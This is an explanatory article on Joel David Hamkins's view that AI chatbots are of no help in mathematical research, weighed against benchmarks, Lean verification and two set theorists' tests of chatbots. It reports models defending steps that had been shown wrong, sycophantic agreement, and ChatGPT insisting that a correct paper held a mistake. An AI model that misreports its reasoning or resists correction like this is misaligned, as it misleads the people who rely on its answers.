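# Joel David Hamkins's judgement that AI models are no help in mathematical research

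## Hamkins, proofs and the language models of late 2025

Joel David Hamkins is an American mathematician and philosopher who works on logic and the mathematics of infinity. In a long interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman released on 31 December 2025, Hamkins said that AI models had been of "basically zero" help to him in mathematics (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*). The remark was striking because models from two AI companies had reached gold-medal scores in the world's leading school mathematics competition that July, and both companies had released new models in the last weeks of the year. How much weight the remark deserves depends a good deal on the kind of mathematics Hamkins does and on which models he could have been using.

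### A set theorist at Notre Dame

Hamkins took his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1994. He taught for more than two decades at the City University of New York, became Professor of Logic at Oxford in 2018, and has held a chair of logic at the University of Notre Dame since 2022. The chair is in the philosophy department, but he also supervises doctoral students in mathematics. He told Fridman that he doesn't really care to decide whether he is a mathematician or a philosopher.

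His main field is set theory, the branch of logic that studies infinite sets and the axioms on which mathematics can be built. It began in the nineteenth century, when Georg Cantor proved that some infinite collections are larger than others. He showed, for example, that a line has more points than there are whole numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute the existence of a size between these two. The axioms therefore leave some questions in set theory unanswered, and much of the work consists of building alternative universes of sets in which a given statement holds or fails. Philosophers know Hamkins for his view that these universes are all real, and that there is no single true one to look for among them.

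According to the University of Notre Dame's page *Joel David Hamkins*, he is also the top user of MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians ask and answer questions. Many of his papers started there. As he described it to Fridman, someone posts a question, he answers part of it, a third person sees how to finish, and the three write it up. He says he has close to a hundred co-authors. Someone who works like this can quickly get very good help from other people, so an AI model would have to be very good to add to it.

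### What mathematicians do, and what a proof has to do

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, wrote that mathematicians are after human understanding, and that theorems count so far as they help people think more clearly. He complained that the popular picture, in which mathematicians start from axioms and look for a path to a theorem, leaves out where the questions come from and misidentifies what they are trying to produce. Mathematicians therefore spend most of their working days on things other than writing proofs, such as trying examples, guessing at what might be true, looking for a counterexample (a single object that shows a general statement to be false), finding out who has already done the work, choosing a better definition, and explaining ideas.

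Hamkins calls his method playful curiosity. He changes small things in a problem, or tries an idea on a favourite example, until he sees a way through. He likes short arguments for surprising results, and one of his theorems with Alexei Miasnikov is a good example. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually halt. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that a procedure can tell for almost every program, on one standard model of a computer in which a reading head moves along a tape with a left-hand end. A random program will very probably move its head off the end of the tape before it does anything complicated, which settles whether it halts.

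A model could be useful at any one of these stages and useless at the others. Mistakes do the most harm in the proof, an argument in which every step follows from axioms, definitions or results already proved. Here is a short attempt that fails. Let a and b be equal, nonzero numbers.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
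5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. 2b = b (put b for a, since they are equal)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

Every step is sound except the fifth, which divides by a − b. Since a equals b, this is division by zero, which arithmetic does not allow. Lines 6 and 7 follow from line 5, so the error leaves them unproven too. It also leads to further false results. Subtracting 1 from both sides of the last line gives 1 = 0, and multiplying both sides of that by any number makes the number equal zero. A proof with one invalid line out of seven does not establish its conclusion, which may be false, as it is here, or may be true but need a better argument.

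In research the bad step is seldom so easy to see. Fukui's history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), recounts that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and that questions from a referee, Nick Katz, then exposed a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor a year to repair. Vladimir Voevodsky found years after publication that a key lemma (a smaller result used to prove a main theorem) in one of his own papers was wrong. Nobody had noticed, because readers rarely check the hard technical parts of a trusted author's work. Hamkins had a similar experience on a smaller scale when he wrote about chess on an infinite board. His co-author, a chess master, kept finding positions where the other side could simply take a pawn, and the argument failed.

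### From predicting text to scoring attempts

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and reason. In the first stage, the program is given the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every word or fragment that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the program's billions of numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. If p is the probability the program gave that fragment, training reduces the average of −log p over the training text.

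Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. In algebra books the words "divide both sides by a − b" nearly always come before the divided equation, and a program that had learned only that pattern would write line 5 above. Many people distrust language models for this reason. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that a language model at its core just predicts what text comes next, and that she would never trust one for a proof she could not verify herself.

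Her description fits the first stage better than the second, which is reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model attempts a problem many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), described this as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad. Scoring is easy when the answer is a number. Proofs are harder to score, as Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu pointed out, and a model can reach the correct number through a faulty argument.

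Developers also let the models work for longer. A reasoning model writes out pages of working before it answers, and by mid-2025 the OpenAI team had extended this working time from minutes to hours, with gains that surprised them. A model of late 2025 still produced text a fragment at a time, but its probabilities reflected both what people tend to write and what had scored well in training. Experiments are needed to determine how far that goes towards sound reasoning, because the training method does not settle the question.

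### A chat answer and a Lean proof

Most people use these programs as chat models, typing a question in ordinary language and getting an answer that nothing outside the model has checked. If the answer is a proof, the reader has to find any bad steps.

Lean, by contrast, is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. The rule in its library for cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero. To get from line 4 to line 5 of the false proof, the user would have to prove that a − b is not zero, having assumed that a equals b. No such proof exists, so Lean rejects the file. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, their lecture notes from MIT, that the kernel is the part one has to trust; the proofs it checks may come from anyone or anything. This makes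 Lean well suited to checking proofs from a language model, whose good and bad arguments look so alike.

Checking proofs with Lean had two important limits in 2025. First, Lean checks only the statement it receives, so a person still has to judge whether that statement means what it should. Second, formalisation, which means writing a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check them, was slow and took a lot of labour. In a well-known case dated by Fukui, Peter Scholze asked in December 2020 for help verifying a central theorem of his own that he was unsure of, and the volunteers finished in July 2022. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend helped formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, by taking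 on one small goal at a time. AI was beginning to take over some of this work. According to the timeline on Lean's website, the company Harmonic released Aristotle, an AI system for mathematics that works with Lean, in October 2025. But a mathematician who asked a chatbot a question that December did not get an answer checked in Lean unless he arranged the check himself.

### What was on sale

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, starting with paying customers. It came in three versions: Instant for quick questions, Thinking for longer problems, and Pro for hard problems worth a wait. Software developers paid twelve times as much per unit of text for Pro as for the standard model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that Thinking correctly answered every question on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition. It also solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three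 tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level problems, and 14.6% in the fourth and hardest tier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) in the hardest tier when the research group Epoch AI typed them into the ChatGPT website by hand, compared with 19% for Google's best model. The article adds that some of the mathematicians who read Pro's solutions found them imprecise.

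Google's best model was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced that anyone could use it in the Gemini app. On 4 December, Google gave subscribers to its most expensive plan a slower mode called Deep Think, which explores several approaches in parallel (Doshi 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). Google's models had improved sharply within the year. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4%, according to VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3*. Other models on sale included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

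Most of these tests check only the final answer, so they are weak evidence about proofs. OpenAI told customers to double-check anything critical. It also reported that, without web search, 12% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to a sample of real ChatGPT queries contained an error, using other models to detect the errors.

### The olympiad, and why research is different

The other famous result of 2025 depended on written proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems over two days, each worth seven points for a complete written proof. That July, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 human contestants, 26 scored higher. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal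 standard* that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both models wrote in ordinary mathematical prose, within the students' time limit. A year earlier, Google's systems had reached silver, but only after experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and with two or three days of computing.

The public did not have access to these models. When testers at the site MathArena gave the same problems to models already on the market, Riehl wrote, none produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one, taking the best of four tries. Epoch AI also doubted that the gold medals showed much new ability. On a difficulty scale kept by the American team's coach, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, within reach of earlier systems, and the unsolved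 one rated 50. Epoch AI was impressed by the medal-winning models' reliability, since each had one submission per problem and made no logical slip in five proofs. That finding is more interesting for anyone worried about wrong arguments, though the five problems were fairly easy by olympiad standards.

Olympiad contestants also know that each problem has already been solved with methods a gifted teenager can know, and they have ninety minutes on average to solve it. A researcher may be working on a statement that is false, badly formulated or, in set theory, impossible to prove or disprove from the axioms. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, whom Riehl quotes, arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there."

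A program that learns from text may also have little to learn from in a research specialism. Competition problems and their solutions fill books and websites, while a specialism's ideas may be found only in a few papers and in the memories of a few dozen people. Thurston remarked that basic concepts in one subfield are often unfamiliar to mathematicians in neighbouring ones, and that some of what specialists all know may have no written source. This fits Riehl's experience with chatbots, which tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the edge of her field, category theory. There, every model she asked applied a rule from ordinary categories to infinite-dimensional ones for which specialists know it fails.

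Still, by December there was at least one clear case of a model on public sale proving something new. The question came from statistics: if data follow a bell curve with a known centre and an unknown spread, does each extra observation reduce the expected error of the standard estimate? Researchers had found closely related settings in which more data makes things worse, but this textbook case was open. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes how the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the question with no outline or hints and got a proof that the error always falls. After they and outside experts had checked the proof, they got extensions to higher dimensions by asking simple follow-up questions. OpenAI chose which success to report, and the question was sharply defined, so the case shows that such help was possible but not how often a mathematician could expect it.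 OpenAI also cautioned that the models were "not independent researchers" and could still make mistakes or rely on unstated assumptions.

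## What Hamkins said and how it was reported

Hamkins gave his opinion of AI late in a nearly four-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the podcast's published transcript, the exchange runs from 3:35:28 to 3:45:00 and has no chapter heading of its own. They had been talking about infinite chess when Fridman brought up AI "before I forget". He asked whether Hamkins, with his many co-authors, saw AI as a potentially great collaborator, and what part such systems might play in future. A collaborator is a high standard, since even a search engine can save a mathematician days of work without meeting it.

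Hamkins talked for about six and a half minutes before Fridman replied. His answer contains six claims that other people's evidence can support or undermine:

1. The models had been no help to him in mathematics.
2. The arguments they gave him were typically wrong.
3. When he pointed out the exact error, they defended it.
4. Their developers build them to produce what sounds like a proof, not what is one.
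5. When other mathematicians report success, the ideas may have come from the mathematicians.
6. A model tied to Lean is a different matter from a chat model.

Claims 1 to 3 describe what happened when Hamkins typed in a question, and he is the best source on that. He stated claim 4 flatly, but it concerns how companies train their models, and he has no such authority on that subject. He offered claim 5 only as something he wondered about.

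### Wrong answers and the time they cost

Hamkins had used "various systems", including paid ones, and said they typically gave him "garbage answers" to mathematical questions. He therefore called himself a skeptic about the current value of these systems for mathematical reasoning. This is narrower than a verdict on AI in mathematics, because he was describing his own use and spoke throughout of arguments and reasoning. He didn't say whether he had ever asked a model to find an old paper, work through examples or look for a counterexample, where a wrong answer is often quick to spot.

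A source that is often wrong can still be worth asking. Suppose a mathematician needs C hours to check a model's argument, a correct argument would save S hours of work, and the model is right with probability p. Each question then saves pS − C hours on average, so asking saves time if p is above C/S. With one hour of checking and five hours saved, a model that is right one time in four is worth using. If each wrong argument also leads to A hours of dispute about whether it is wrong, p must be above (C + A)/(S + A). With two hours of dispute, the model has to be right more than about 43% of the time. In research, following an unfamiliar argument may take nearly as long as finding one's own, so C can be close to S, and then only a very reliable model saves time.

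Hamkins gave no figure for p, and nobody can work one out from what he said. He named no model, described no question and didn't say how often he had tried. The number of tries matters because a model that can answer a quarter of someone's questions will still fail on ten in a row about one time in eighteen, but on forty in a row only about one time in 100,000. Forty failures in a row would therefore be good evidence that the model is worse than that.

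GPT-5.2 went on sale less than three weeks before the interview came out, and Hamkins may have done his experiments months earlier, with much weaker models. His answer is good evidence that an expert tried paid models at some point before the end of 2025 and got nothing from them, but it isn't evidence of how the best model of December 2025 would have done on the same questions.

### A pawn left hanging

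Just before the AI question, Hamkins had described how Cory Evans ("Corey" in the transcript), his co-author on infinite chess, corrected his arguments. Evans is a US national master who had coached Hamkins's son. In one of the positions they published, White is certain to win, but Black decides how long the win takes. With the first move, Black in effect chooses a whole number of any size, and every later move brings the count down until White gives checkmate. White therefore cannot guarantee mate in n moves for any n fixed in advance. Set theorists give such a position the value omega, their name for the first number after all the whole numbers.

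The proof depends on every piece staying where the design needs it. Evans would point out that a pawn was hanging (the other side could take it for nothing) or that a bishop could escape the area meant to confine it. Either fault might give Black an escape or White a faster win, which would invalidate the count. Hamkins made almost all the positions himself, and the two went through many rounds of correction before their arguments worked. They reached omega cubed in their first paper and omega to the fourth in a second, written with Hamkins's doctoral student Norman Perlmutter.

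Hamkins was the one who kept making mistakes in that collaboration, and he doesn't expect a partner to be right the first time. Evans named a pawn, Hamkins changed the position, and the next version was better. With the AI models, Hamkins had Evans's role of pointing out errors. He would point to the exact step that failed, and the model would reply that it was "totally fine". He told Fridman that if a person treated him like that, he would refuse to talk to that person again, though with AI one has to overlook such flaws.

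This makes claim 3 more damaging than claim 2. A wrong argument can be developed into a right one, as it was with Evans, but only if the model takes the correction into account. Hamkins gave no example of a dispute with a model, so outsiders can't judge one. A logician of his experience is unlikely to be wrong often about a step he has singled out. It would still be useful to know whether the model repeated the step unchanged, gave a new reason for it or misread the objection, because rewording the objection might fix a misreading.

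### Homework that looked like a textbook

Hamkins also explained the wrong arguments. In his view, a language model is geared toward producing arguments that sound like proofs, which makes it dangerous to anyone who isn't on guard. He illustrated the danger with a story from his student days at Caltech, when he typed up his homework in LaTeX, the typesetting program in which mathematicians now write most of their papers. His CV dates his Caltech degree to 1988, when LaTeX was still in its early years. He thought the pages were beautiful, but his grades were terrible because he had been making "bonehead mistakes". Until then he had seen mathematics typeset like that only in published books, where it was almost always right, so the look of his own pages had stopped him from reading them critically.

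His error can be explained with odds. A professional look should multiply the odds that an argument is correct, judged before seeing the typesetting, by the share of correct arguments that look professional divided by the share of wrong arguments that do. When only publishers typeset mathematics, few wrong arguments looked professional, so this ratio was large and the look of a page was good evidence. A student with LaTeX gives right and wrong solutions the same look, so the ratio falls to one and the look is no evidence. Chat models have had a similar effect on mathematical prose, because they phrase bad arguments as confidently as good ones.

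The story also concerns how people read proofs. Even if a developer trained a model purely for correctness, its remaining errors would be written in good mathematical prose, which readers have learned from books to trust. Hamkins wrote his own homework and could have remembered where he had been unsure, but someone reading a model's proof has no such memory to rely on.

His description of the models themselves is harder to assess, because whether a text sounds like a proof depends on the reader. The right vocabulary may be enough to impress a beginner, but a set theorist who checks every line will accept only a proof, or something very close to one. Sounding like a proof is therefore a fairly good aim only if the judge is strict. Hamkins's description, like Riehl's remark about predicting text, fits the first stage of training better than reinforcement learning, where the judge's strictness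 depends on how the developer scores the attempts.

Hamkins also had a deeper doubt, which was whether anyone could get genuine mathematical insight from a system that works from how words appear on a page and has no grasp of the concepts behind them. This fits a little awkwardly with the start of his answer, where he distinguished today's systems from future ones, because a doubt about the whole method also applies to future language models, however few errors they make.

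It also fits his general view of proof. A few minutes later Fridman asked him for the most beautiful idea in philosophy, and he chose the distinction between truth and proof. Truth, he said, concerns how things are, and proof concerns how people come to know it. On that view, a reader who accepts an argument because it resembles a proof hasn't come to know anything, even if the theorem is true. But a mathematician who checks a sound argument line by line does come to know its conclusion, whether or not the model that wrote it understood the argument.

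### Other people's successes

Hamkins said that several prominent mathematicians whom he respects enormously find the models helpful, which often surprises him. He said that perhaps he wasn't using the models well and needed to improve his skill. He also said that the successes might have taken a huge amount of interaction, with the ideas really coming from these great mathematicians.

Both explanations could be true at once. If a skilled user gets good results by telling the model a great deal, part of the skill may be already having the idea. Separating the two requires a record of the conversation, including everything the person typed before the idea appeared. Hamkins mentioned no such record. His suspicion is reasonable, but his only support for it was the contrast with his own results.

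Fridman said that a user has to load in everything possible, from a body of earlier work to a way of thinking, and that he had become better at this with practice. He said the system, whose knowledge far exceeds his own, gave him connections between distant fields, which he valued as inspiration rather than as answers. He admitted that this took patience and that he often thought the system didn't understand at all. He saw promise in AI as a good collaborator, which he distinguished from a source of "true genius-level insights".

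"It's probably true," Hamkins replied. Fridman's account doesn't really contradict him. It comes close to claim 5, because a person who uses a model for inspiration still has to find the answer. It also came from programming, where Hamkins had already called AI "amazingly powerful and helpful". Fridman attributed part of the difference to the amount of code available for training. Programmers have another advantage, which neither man mentioned. They can often see that a program fails as soon as they run it, whereas an error in a proof goes unnoticed until a reader finds the bad step.

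Hamkins made an exception for models tied to a formal proof checker such as Lean, which gives mathematicians something like that test. He called this a totally different way of operating, but said no more about it and didn't claim to have tried it. The exception follows from his own argument. If the danger is that readers mistake good prose for good reasoning, a checker that ignores the prose removes most of that danger. Lean would also end the kind of dispute that annoyed him, because a file with a bad step won't pass even if the model repeatedly labels the step correct. But Lean doesn't improve a model's ideas, so a mathematician using both could still get no help.

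The exchange ended with a discussion of MathOverflow. Hamkins assumed that the site's answers were in the training data, and Fridman joked that Hamkins was essentially talking to himself. "Yeah, maybe," said Hamkins. This could explain claim 1, since Hamkins is the site's top user and has less to learn from a model trained on it than almost anyone else, but it would not explain the wrong arguments.

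### From the answer to the headlines

News sites reported the remarks in the first days of January 2026. OfficeChai, one of the first, headlined its article with the statement that language models are currently not helpful at all for mathematical research and give garbage answers. Other headlines used the word "useless", which Hamkins did not use in his answer.

OfficeChai kept the word "currently", and its headline is mostly close to what Hamkins said, but it turned his statement that he hadn't found the models helpful into a claim that they don't help mathematical research. His colleagues' good experiences are compatible with his statement but would make the headline false. "Useless" goes further, since it suggests that nobody could get anything out of the models, and Hamkins had said that people he admires do.

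The effect on readers is visible on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where ablaba's post *LLMs Are Currently Not Helpful at All for Math Research* linked to the article. The commenter NitpickLawyer found such "absolutist takes" hard to believe when prominent mathematicians, above all the Fields medallist Terence Tao, had spoken highly of the tools. NitpickLawyer also suspected that senior people who dismiss AI have often tried it once, years ago, in the most basic way. Another commenter, erelong, called it a "skill issue" and objected to any implication that the tools were useless to others. These objections repeated qualifications Hamkins had already made, since he had mentioned colleagues who disagreed with him and had said that his own skill might be at fault.

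A commenter called measurablefunc pointed out that Tao works mainly in analytic number theory and Hamkins in logic and the foundations of mathematics, so both men could be right about their own fields. Hamkins hadn't raised this possible explanation for why his experience differed from his colleagues', which is a third alongside his own lack of skill and their unnoticed contributions. Another commenter, imtringued, had found the models a great help in discovering unfamiliar mathematical concepts without reading hundreds of pages first. That is a different kind of help from providing a correct argument, and someone who knows a field as well as Hamkins knows his would need it less.

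On claim 3, the programmer mcv had seen nearly the opposite behaviour. When mcv corrected Anthropic's Claude Opus, it was more likely to answer "You're absolutely correct!" than to call the mistake fine, though its code for complex problems still looked plausible but was wrong. Agreeing too readily is also a fault, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model tends to go along with what the user says or assumes, even when it is false. Such a model would not have argued with Hamkins, but it might not have fixed the proof either. It would also have agreed with him when he was wrong, which Evans never did.

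Several commenters arrived at claim 6 on their own. j16sdiz expected a formal proof system to save Hamkins the lengthy debates, but not to help a model discover new mathematics. 112233 replied that getting the formal statement right might be the hard part. The thread is weak evidence about the models, because its members are anonymous and volunteered their own stories. Like Hamkins, demirbey05 reported almost always getting wrong answers to hard mathematical questions, and gave no more detail than Hamkins did.

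No later statement by Hamkins about AI has turned up. Hamkins's CV lists articles and books from 2025 and 2026 on infinity, games, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, and none of their titles concerns AI. He writes a newsletter, Infinitely More, and has an account on X, so he may have mentioned AI there in passing.

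## Two tests of chatbots on set theory, December 2025 and January 2026

Hamkins published none of his conversations with AI models, so nobody can check how they went. But within three weeks of the interview's release, two other people wrote about asking chatbots questions about set theory. Alexander Pruss, a philosopher at Baylor University with a doctorate in mathematics, asked Gemini and ChatGPT for help with questions he wanted answered. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist at the University of Leeds, tried to trick ChatGPT by asking it to find the mistake in a correct paper of his own. Neither published a full log, but both recorded what they asked and how the answers went wrong.

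### Cantor's theorem without the Axiom of Choice

Pruss writes in *Using general purpose LLMs to help with set theory questions* (2025) that he first wanted to know whether one can prove a certain stronger version of Cantor's theorem without the Axiom of Choice.

Cantor's theorem, which has a short proof, is that every set, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members. A set with three members, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. The theorem generalizes the discovery that some infinite collections are larger than others.

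1. Suppose that f gives each member x of a set A a subset f(x) of A, and that every subset of A turns up as f(x) for some x.
2. Let D be the set of all members x of A that do not belong to f(x).
3. D is a subset of A, so D = f(d) for some member d.
4. If d belongs to D, then d belongs to f(d), so by the definition of D it does not belong to D.
5. If d does not belong to D, then d does not belong to f(d), so by the definition of D it does belong to D.
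6. Both cases are impossible, so no such f exists.

This is a proof by contradiction, so steps 1 to 3, though correct, prove nothing without steps 4 and 5.

The Axiom of Choice states that from any collection of non-empty sets one can choose one member of each. Bertrand Russell illustrated it with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. The rule "take the left one" picks a shoe from every pair, but the socks in a pair are alike, so choosing a sock from every pair requires the axiom. Mathematicians write ZF for the standard axioms without Choice and ZFC for the axioms with it. Cantor's proof works in ZF because step 2 defines D by a rule.

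Some stronger versions of Cantor's theorem hold without Choice, and others can fail. In *A generalized Cantor theorem in ZF*, Shen (2021) proved that even infinitely many copies of an infinite set M, one for each whole number, have too few members to match every subset of M. With Choice this follows from Cantor's theorem, because all those copies together are no larger than M. Without Choice they may be larger, so a separate proof is needed. Another plausible strengthening says that the ways of dividing an infinite set into finite pieces outnumber its members. This is true with Choice, because there are then as many of these divisions as subsets. But in *Cantor's theorem may fail for finitary partitions*, Shen showed that ZF allows an infinite set with enough members to match every such division. Pruss didn't state which strengthening he had in mind, but a confident yes or no to this type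 of question is worth little without a proof.

Gemini announced a proof by contradiction and derived several correct consequences from the assumption. It then stated that these led to a contradiction, added remarks that contained none, and declared the proof complete. In the text that followed, the model seemed to Pruss to be half noticing that the contradiction was missing. This is like skipping from step 3 above to step 6. A reader who looks only for false deductions may find nothing to object to until the end. Pruss knew how such a proof should end, because on 4 December he had published an argument of his own, in *Thoughts and pluralities of worlds* (2025), that ends as Cantor's does, with an object that can be neither inside a certain collection nor outside it.

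One step of Gemini's proof also needed more explanation, which the model offered to supply. The explanation sounded right but made unstated use of the Axiom of Choice, which Pruss had ruled out in his question. When he pointed this out, Gemini admitted it but replied that it had used only a weaker, widely accepted form of the axiom. This was true, but it didn't answer his objection, because a weaker form can still go beyond ZF. One common weak form, for example, allows choices only from a list of sets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It would work for a numbered list of sock pairs, but it can't be proved in ZF.

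ChatGPT made a different mistake, which Pruss doesn't describe. He wrote that both models produced something that "at the local level looked like a proof, but wasn't." This is very close to Hamkins's complaint, and Pruss wanted the answer and had no reason to make the models look bad. He eventually asked on MathOverflow and got a correct answer.

### A wrong answer that led to the right one

Pruss's other experience was better. He was thinking about Martin's Axiom, an extra axiom of set theory that he knew little about, and wanted to know whether there is an upper limit on the number of points in a certain kind of space. A space here is a set of points in which some subsets count as open regions, as intervals without their endpoints do on a line. Pruss's spaces were compact and Hausdorff, two standard conditions that make a space easier to work with. They also satisfied the countable chain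 condition, which rules out any uncountable collection of non-overlapping open regions. A collection is uncountable if it has too many members to number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Gemini answered that there is a limit. It called the question a classic and relied on what it described as a deep 1974 result of Shapirovskii. According to Gemini, this result implies that every such space is separable, meaning that some countable set has points in every open region, as the set of fractions does on a line. If that were true, the limit would follow, because a separable Hausdorff space has at most as many points as there are collections of sets of whole numbers.

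Pruss says he didn't pay enough attention to a warning sign in Gemini's explanation, which included the condition "cc(X) = cc(X)". Every space meets this condition, because it only requires a quantity to equal itself, so it can't be what makes a deep theorem work.

Pruss had trouble finding Shapirovskii's paper, so he asked ChatGPT whether all such spaces are separable. ChatGPT's short answer was "Not provable in ZFC", and it added that the existence of a counterexample is independent of the axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. The addition was wrong. Pruss searched the web and found an answer on a question-and-answer page that, together with a basic theorem, gives a counterexample in ZFC, and he checked it himself. He called ChatGPT's short answer false, which is a little harsh, since the counterexample means that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that all such spaces are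 separable. A lower-ranked answer on the same page gave another counterexample, whose existence is independent of the axioms, and Pruss suspected that ChatGPT had read too much into it.

In a standard counterexample, each point of the space is one way of setting every switch in a collection on or off. The space is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and it satisfies the countable chain condition however many switches there are. By Cantor's theorem there are more settings than switches, so the space can be made arbitrarily large by adding switches. A large enough space has too many points to be separable.

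Refuting the claim about separability did not settle Pruss's original question, because a false premise can lead to a true conclusion. He thought a little more about the counterexample and saw from it that there is no limit. Gemini's answer was wrong, but it had connected the two questions. Pruss counted this as real help and admitted that he should have seen the connection himself. A wrong answer can therefore still be useful, at least to a reader who can tell which part of it to keep.

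Out of curiosity, he then tried each question on the other model. In a new session, Gemini gave much the same wrong answer about separability as ChatGPT, contradicting its own first reply. ChatGPT correctly answered that there is no upper limit, though Pruss noted that it had an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. It also stated an inequality and then relied on the opposite one.

Of the six answers he got to three questions, one reached the right conclusion and none gave a sound argument. This supports claim 2, that the models' arguments are typically wrong, but six answers are too few for a reliable rate, and he used the default settings. In a comment under the post, he reported that Gemini 3 Pro got the question about the limit right and added that "things can be expected to improve."

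### Looking for the mistake in a correct paper

Karagila had seen a few recent papers that, in his view, people had clearly prepared with a chatbot. They contained mistakes that would be obvious to an expert but perhaps to nobody else. He thought a main reason for such bad work was that chatbots try to please their users, and this worry led to his test. As he reported in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened* (2026), a blog post dated 12 January, he gave the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 a link to *The first measurable can be the first inaccessible cardinal* (Gitik, Hayut and Karagila, 2024) and asked where the mistake was in "the incorrect proof" of one of the paper's theorems. The paper had stood up to scrutiny, and a journal had accepted it.

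The paper concerns large cardinals, infinite sizes so big that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Set theorists use them to compare the strength of assumptions. An inaccessible cardinal is too big to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. A measurable cardinal is one whose subsets can be divided, in a suitably consistent way, into large and small, and such a division is called a measure. With the Axiom of Choice, the smallest measurable cardinal is far above the smallest inaccessible one. Without Choice the two can be the same, and the paper's question is how strong an assumption this requires.

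Gitik, Hayut and Karagila prove an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they show that it is enough to assume a κ⁺⁺-supercompact cardinal, which is a very large type of cardinal. For the lower bound, which is the theorem in Karagila's question, they show that any universe in which the two cardinals coincide contains a smaller universe that satisfies Choice and in which κ has Mitchell order at least κ + 1. Mitchell order ranks measurable cardinals, all of which have order at least 1. A measurable cardinal has order at least 2 if the measurable cardinals below it form a large set under one of its normal measures (measures with a certain extra property). Higher orders are defined similarly.

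ChatGPT's first reply was vague and amounted to saying that the result would need a κ⁺⁺-supercompact cardinal and that the best known lower bound was order 2. Karagila credited the model with finding real results. The supercompact cardinal is his paper's upper bound, and *Small measurable cardinals* (Hayut and Karagila, 2022) had proved the lower bound of 2. But both facts are in the abstract of the disputed paper, so ChatGPT could have written the reply without reading the proof. Neither fact points to a mistake, either. If someone proves that an object costs at least $10, the proof isn't undermined by the fact that $100 would be enough to buy it, or that an earlier proof had only reached $2.

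When Karagila asked for clarification, ChatGPT broke the proof into steps, one of which was that κ must be both the smallest measurable and the smallest inaccessible cardinal inside the smaller universe. The paper contains no such step and couldn't, because the smaller universe satisfies Choice, and with Choice the two cardinals are never the same.

He answered that this was not what the proof seemed to be doing, and that it relied on repeated use of the Mitchell covering lemma. ChatGPT called this "exactly the right pressure point" and agreed that the objection was correct, but still claimed that the proof contained a mistake, now in its use of the covering lemma.

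ChatGPT's new complaint was that the paper never exhibits the sequence of measures that order κ + 1 requires. In support, it gave Karagila an incorrect explanation of the Mitchell order, claiming that a normal measure on κ can count the smaller cardinals of order at least α as a large set without κ having order above α. For α = 1, this would mean that κ can have a normal measure that counts the smaller measurable cardinals as a large set and still not have order 2, but having such a measure is just what order 2 requires. Hayut and Karagila had used this fact to establish their bound of 2, as Gitik and colleagues recount in the disputed paper. ChatGPT's claim therefore contradicted the proof of a bound it had cited as the best known result.

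Karagila objected repeatedly, each time saying that he was confused and citing a relevant definition or theorem. ChatGPT did not change its position. Its replies included the claim that normality doesn't matter, although the inference depends on it. The conversation ended when he used up his free allowance, and ChatGPT had not given a correct argument by then.

Gitik and colleagues explain that their argument about the covering lemma stops at κ + 1 because it needs a small auxiliary model, which is no longer small once the order reaches κ. They leave open whether anyone can improve the bound. A chatbot that had read the paper closely could have reported this limit of their method and added that the proof appeared to be correct.

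### A neutral question, and two tries with Gemini

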